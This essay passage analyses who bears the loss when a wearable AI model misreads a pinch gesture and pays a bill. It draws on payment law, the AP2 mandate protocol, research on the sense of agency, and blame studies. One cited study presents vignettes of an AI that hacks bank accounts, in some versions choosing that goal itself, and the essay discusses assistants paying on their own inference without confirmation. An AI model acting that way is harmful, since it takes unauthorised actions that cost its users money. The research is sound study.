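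Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, an online trader must ensure that consumers explicitly acknowledge that an order obliges them to pay. If they order by pressing a button, its label must make this obligation clear, or the consumer is not bound. In the 2022 case *Fuhrmann-2*, the EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count. The rule relies on the consumer reading them. If an assistant presses a correctly labelled button, it is unclear whether the wearer has acknowledged the obligation to pay.

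The right to withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days is a simpler remedy. Since 19 June 2026, traders who sell through an online interface must provide a withdrawal function there. Withdrawal would undo the kettle purchase, but not a payment for electricity the household has already used.

### Mistaken payments and data consent

US Regulation E limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. The limit is $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card or other access device within two business days of learning of the loss, and can reach $500 after that. A consumer who doesn't report a transfer within 60 days of the statement can face further losses.

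A transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. Each condition is a problem for the wearer. If the assistant is only a tool, the wearer may have initiated the payment. If the wearer owed the $84.20, paying it cancelled a debt, which is a benefit. The definition also generally excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave access to the account, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A wearer who linked the assistant to the account might therefore have no claim against the bank, even if the money went to the wrong company.

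Regulation E is stricter about recurring payments, which the consumer must authorise in writing, with a signature or similar authentication. A pinch that an assistant interprets as a wish for automatic payments would not meet this requirement.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with the payment provider. A record that someone used the payment instrument does not necessarily prove such consent. The provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A customer and a bank could in principle agree that a pinch gesture counts as consent, but most online payments also require strong authentication tied to a specific amount and payee, which the payer must be able to see or hear. A pinch made while the lens shows nothing does not meet that requirement.

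Wearers must also report a problem quickly. The Court of Justice held in *Veracash*, an August 2025 ruling under the previous directive, that customers who learn of an unauthorised payment and delay reporting it can lose their refund, even if they report it within the 13-month limit. In November 2025, EU legislators provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation to replace much of the current directive.

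The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has separate rules for consent to the use of personal data. It requires a specific, informed and unambiguous indication of agreement, through a statement or a "clear affirmative action". Silence and inactivity don't qualify. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines accept gestures such as waving at a smart camera, if people are clearly informed and the movement plainly signifies agreement to a specific request. A pinch that selects "keep this picture for 30 days" could therefore be valid consent, but an assistant's inference that the wearer wouldn't mind could not. A company may have another legal basis for processing the data needed to make a payment, so invalid data consent does not make the payment itself unauthorised.

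### Payment mandates

Payment companies are developing signed records of what users have allowed agents to do. Today's payment systems are designed for a human at the checkout and provide little verifiable evidence of what the user intended, according to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The alliance's working groups are continuing to standardise Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), according to the project's website.

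In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent works out what the user wants and writes *mandates* that describe the purchase and payment. The user approves them on a "Trusted Surface", an interface that must not use a language model. The merchant and payment companies then check the mandates with ordinary code. A user who is present approves the finished purchase, while one who will be away approves limits in advance. In the second case, the agent later signs a specific purchase with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies can check that purchase against the limits.

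The specification does not cover how the agent decides what the user wants, such as when it interprets a pinch as "pay the bill". A verified mandate is evidence of what the user saw. If the agent inferred the wrong wish, the mandate proves only that the user approved that inference.

That approval can still decide a dispute. Version 0.1 of AP2 included a "Prompt Playback", the agent's description of the request as it understood it. It also gave the example of an agent that picks blue shoes instead of red. If the user approved the cart, the signed mandate lists blue shoes, which supports the merchant's side of the dispute. If the agent bought them without asking the user, comparing the purchase with the user's signed limits reveals the discrepancy. When a payment follows a pinch made while the lens was empty, there is no approved purchase and there are no signed limits to check.

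Version 0.2 could weaken this evidence by allowing one company to play several or all of the roles, and by allowing the other parties to rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential. If the assistant's maker also ran the approval screen, it would then be vouching for its own assistant's inference.

Mastercard and Google have developed a related record called Verifiable Intent. Fourez (2026) writes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that it links the user's identity, their specific instructions and the resulting purchase, so that everyone in a dispute has the same facts. It suits an instruction such as "book travel within this budget", but a pinch contains no specific instructions to record.

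### Feeling responsible for an assisted action

A mandate can't show whether the wearer meant to pay, and the wearer's own impression may not show this either. Psychologists call the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects the *sense of agency*. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* describes an experiment by Berberian and colleagues in which participants' sense of agency fell as a flight simulator became more automated.

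More automation does not always weaken users' sense of agency. Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, had 30 people direct simulated kitchen robots with their gaze and brain signals. At the most manual level, users steered the robot and repeated their commands whenever it failed to grasp something. At the most automated level, they chose only a food or drink, and the robot did the rest. Sense of agency was significantly lower at the most manual level. Brain signals are noisy, so users who had to issue more commands saw the system misread them more often. But the automated robot worked from a short list of predefined meals, which made the user's wish much easier to identify than after a pinch over a bill. The participants were also healthy adults, whereas such robots are intended for people with severe motor impairments.

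Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025), in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, had 20 people stop a virtual object from slipping, with robotic help that began up to 600 milliseconds after the slip. Participants felt more agency when the help came close to their own reaction time, even when they knew about it, and the help still improved their performance. Davis and colleagues also report earlier experiments, including one by Kasahara and colleagues, which suggest that people mistake a machine's contribution for their own.

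People can feel agency over actions they did not control. *Mine Works Better* describes studies in which researchers made a brain–computer interface appear to respond to participants when it was not. In one study, adding a small share of these false successes raised participants' sense of agency from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7. In *Perceptual simultaneity and its modulation during EMG-triggered motion induction*, a machine stimulated participants' muscles, and several said they were confused about whether they had intended to move.

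These experiments mostly concern movements, so they are only indirect evidence about wishes. But they suggest that if an assistant responds quickly and plausibly to an accidental pinch, the wearer could believe they had asked for the response.

A person can also feel like the author of an action without having intended it. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* uses two conditions from the philosopher Alfred Mele to decide whether a movement was intended. The person's intention must accurately represent the movement, and the person must guide its execution. If the same test applies to payments, a wearer who wanted a photograph but whose assistant made a payment fails the first condition, even if they feel responsible.

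### Who gets the blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), about 160 people read one of three versions of a story about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, then rated how much blame each party deserved, from 0 to 100.

| Who made the decisions | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
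| User told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

A pinch with an empty lens resembles the lower two rows, because the assistant decides what to do. Approving a card that names the payee and amount is closer to the first row, so a confirmation probably moves blame to the wearer. But paying a household bill is not a crime, and people may judge an honest misreading less harshly. In another study, adding the developer to the story made people see the user as less of a cause, but it did not reduce how much they saw the AI as one.

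Blaming the AI doesn't compensate anyone. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 people act as jurors in invented cases, including a faked kidnapping and a loss of data. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, then divided it again after being told that an AI can't legally bear fault. About 36% had blamed the AI at first. In 27% to 73% of the records where the AI was blamed, depending on the calculation, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user.

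In the kitchen example, the wearer is both the user and the victim. Suppose a misdirected payment costs the wearer $1,000, and a juror assigns 60% of the fault to the maker, 30% to the assistant and 10% to the wearer. In a state that reduces damages in proportion to the victim's fault, the wearer can recover $900 if the assistant's share moves to the maker, but only $600 if it moves to the wearer. In a state where any fault by the victim bars a claim, the wearer recovers nothing either way.

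Nguyen and colleagues suggest making anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI liable for the victim's full recoverable damages. That would protect a victim when blame shifts to a separate user. It would do much less for a wearer who is the victim, because the court would still deduct the wearer's own share of the blame.

Madeleine Clare Elish calls a similar pattern the *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to a failure takes the blame, which protects the technological system, even if that person had little control. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over when the autopilot disconnected. A wearer who taps "approve" out of habit could be in a similar position, with a signed record that makes the mistake look like their own.

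Other research also finds that people are willing to blame the user. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) faulted users for not understanding an AI's limits or not walking away, although some blamed the programmer. A German survey described in *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* found strong support for holding users of brain–computer interfaces responsible for the resulting actions. Users themselves tended to deny responsibility when an action failed or did harm.

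### Dividing the loss

Suppose the assistant pays the wearer's $84.20 electricity bill, which the landlord had already paid. The payment overdraws the joint account, and the bank charges $35. The electricity company should normally return the extra $84.20, since nobody owed it, but someone still has to pay the bank's $35 charge.

The best argument for holding the wearer responsible is that only they know what they want, and they can often prevent a mistake by saying two words. They also chose the device and enjoy its convenience. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* reports similar arguments comparing users of these interfaces to drivers or dog owners. But a wearer can't inspect the assistant's priors the way a driver can learn how a car responds to the steering wheel, and someone who pinched by accident didn't know there was a mistake to prevent.

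The alternative is to treat an unintended action as a flaw in the device, which puts the loss on the maker. The maker chooses the priors and the action threshold, and can spread the cost over many customers. Liability also gives it a reason to choose the threshold well. The earlier payment threshold of 0.95 counted the wearer's whole loss. A maker that bears none of that loss but shares the other gains and costs would set the threshold at 1 − 0.5/1, or 0.5. If it must refund the $35 charge, a payment made at a probability of 0.7 costs it $10.50 on average, compared with $1.75 at 0.95.

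The main objection is that a fully liable maker may ask too often. If it bears the whole loss from a mistake but none of the annoyance of being asked, it has no reason to limit its questions, and the confidence it requires before acting without asking rises to 1. This is tolerable for payments, since a wearer who is tired of questions can give a standing instruction. Some people would also falsely claim that they never wanted a payment, and honest customers would pay for those refunds through higher prices.

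Recent laws give the wearer only limited help against the maker. Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed or used an AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the wearer still has to prove the rest of the claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a purely financial loss such as a bank charge.

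Merchants can easily prevent some mistakes. Under version 0.1 of AP2, a merchant that is unsure what the user wants can require the user to return and confirm. This is a good reason to make a shop take back the kettle, but not to charge the electricity company $35. The company received the right amount for a real bill and could not see the pinch. If it had to cover such losses, it might delay or refuse every payment from an assistant.

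In a fair division, the company would return the duplicate payment. The maker would cover the bank charge if nobody confirmed the payment, and the wearer would cover it if they approved a clear card naming the payee and amount. This gives makers an incentive to add cards just to shift the blame, so the card also has to catch wrong payments in practice. An approval is weak grounds for charging the wearer if tests show that wearers approve more than about 22% of wrong payments, the break-even point given earlier.

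If no one can tell from the records what the wearer wanted, whoever has the burden of proof will lose. When the wearer didn't confirm a payment, that burden should fall on the assistant's maker, because it could have obtained better evidence by having the assistant ask one question.
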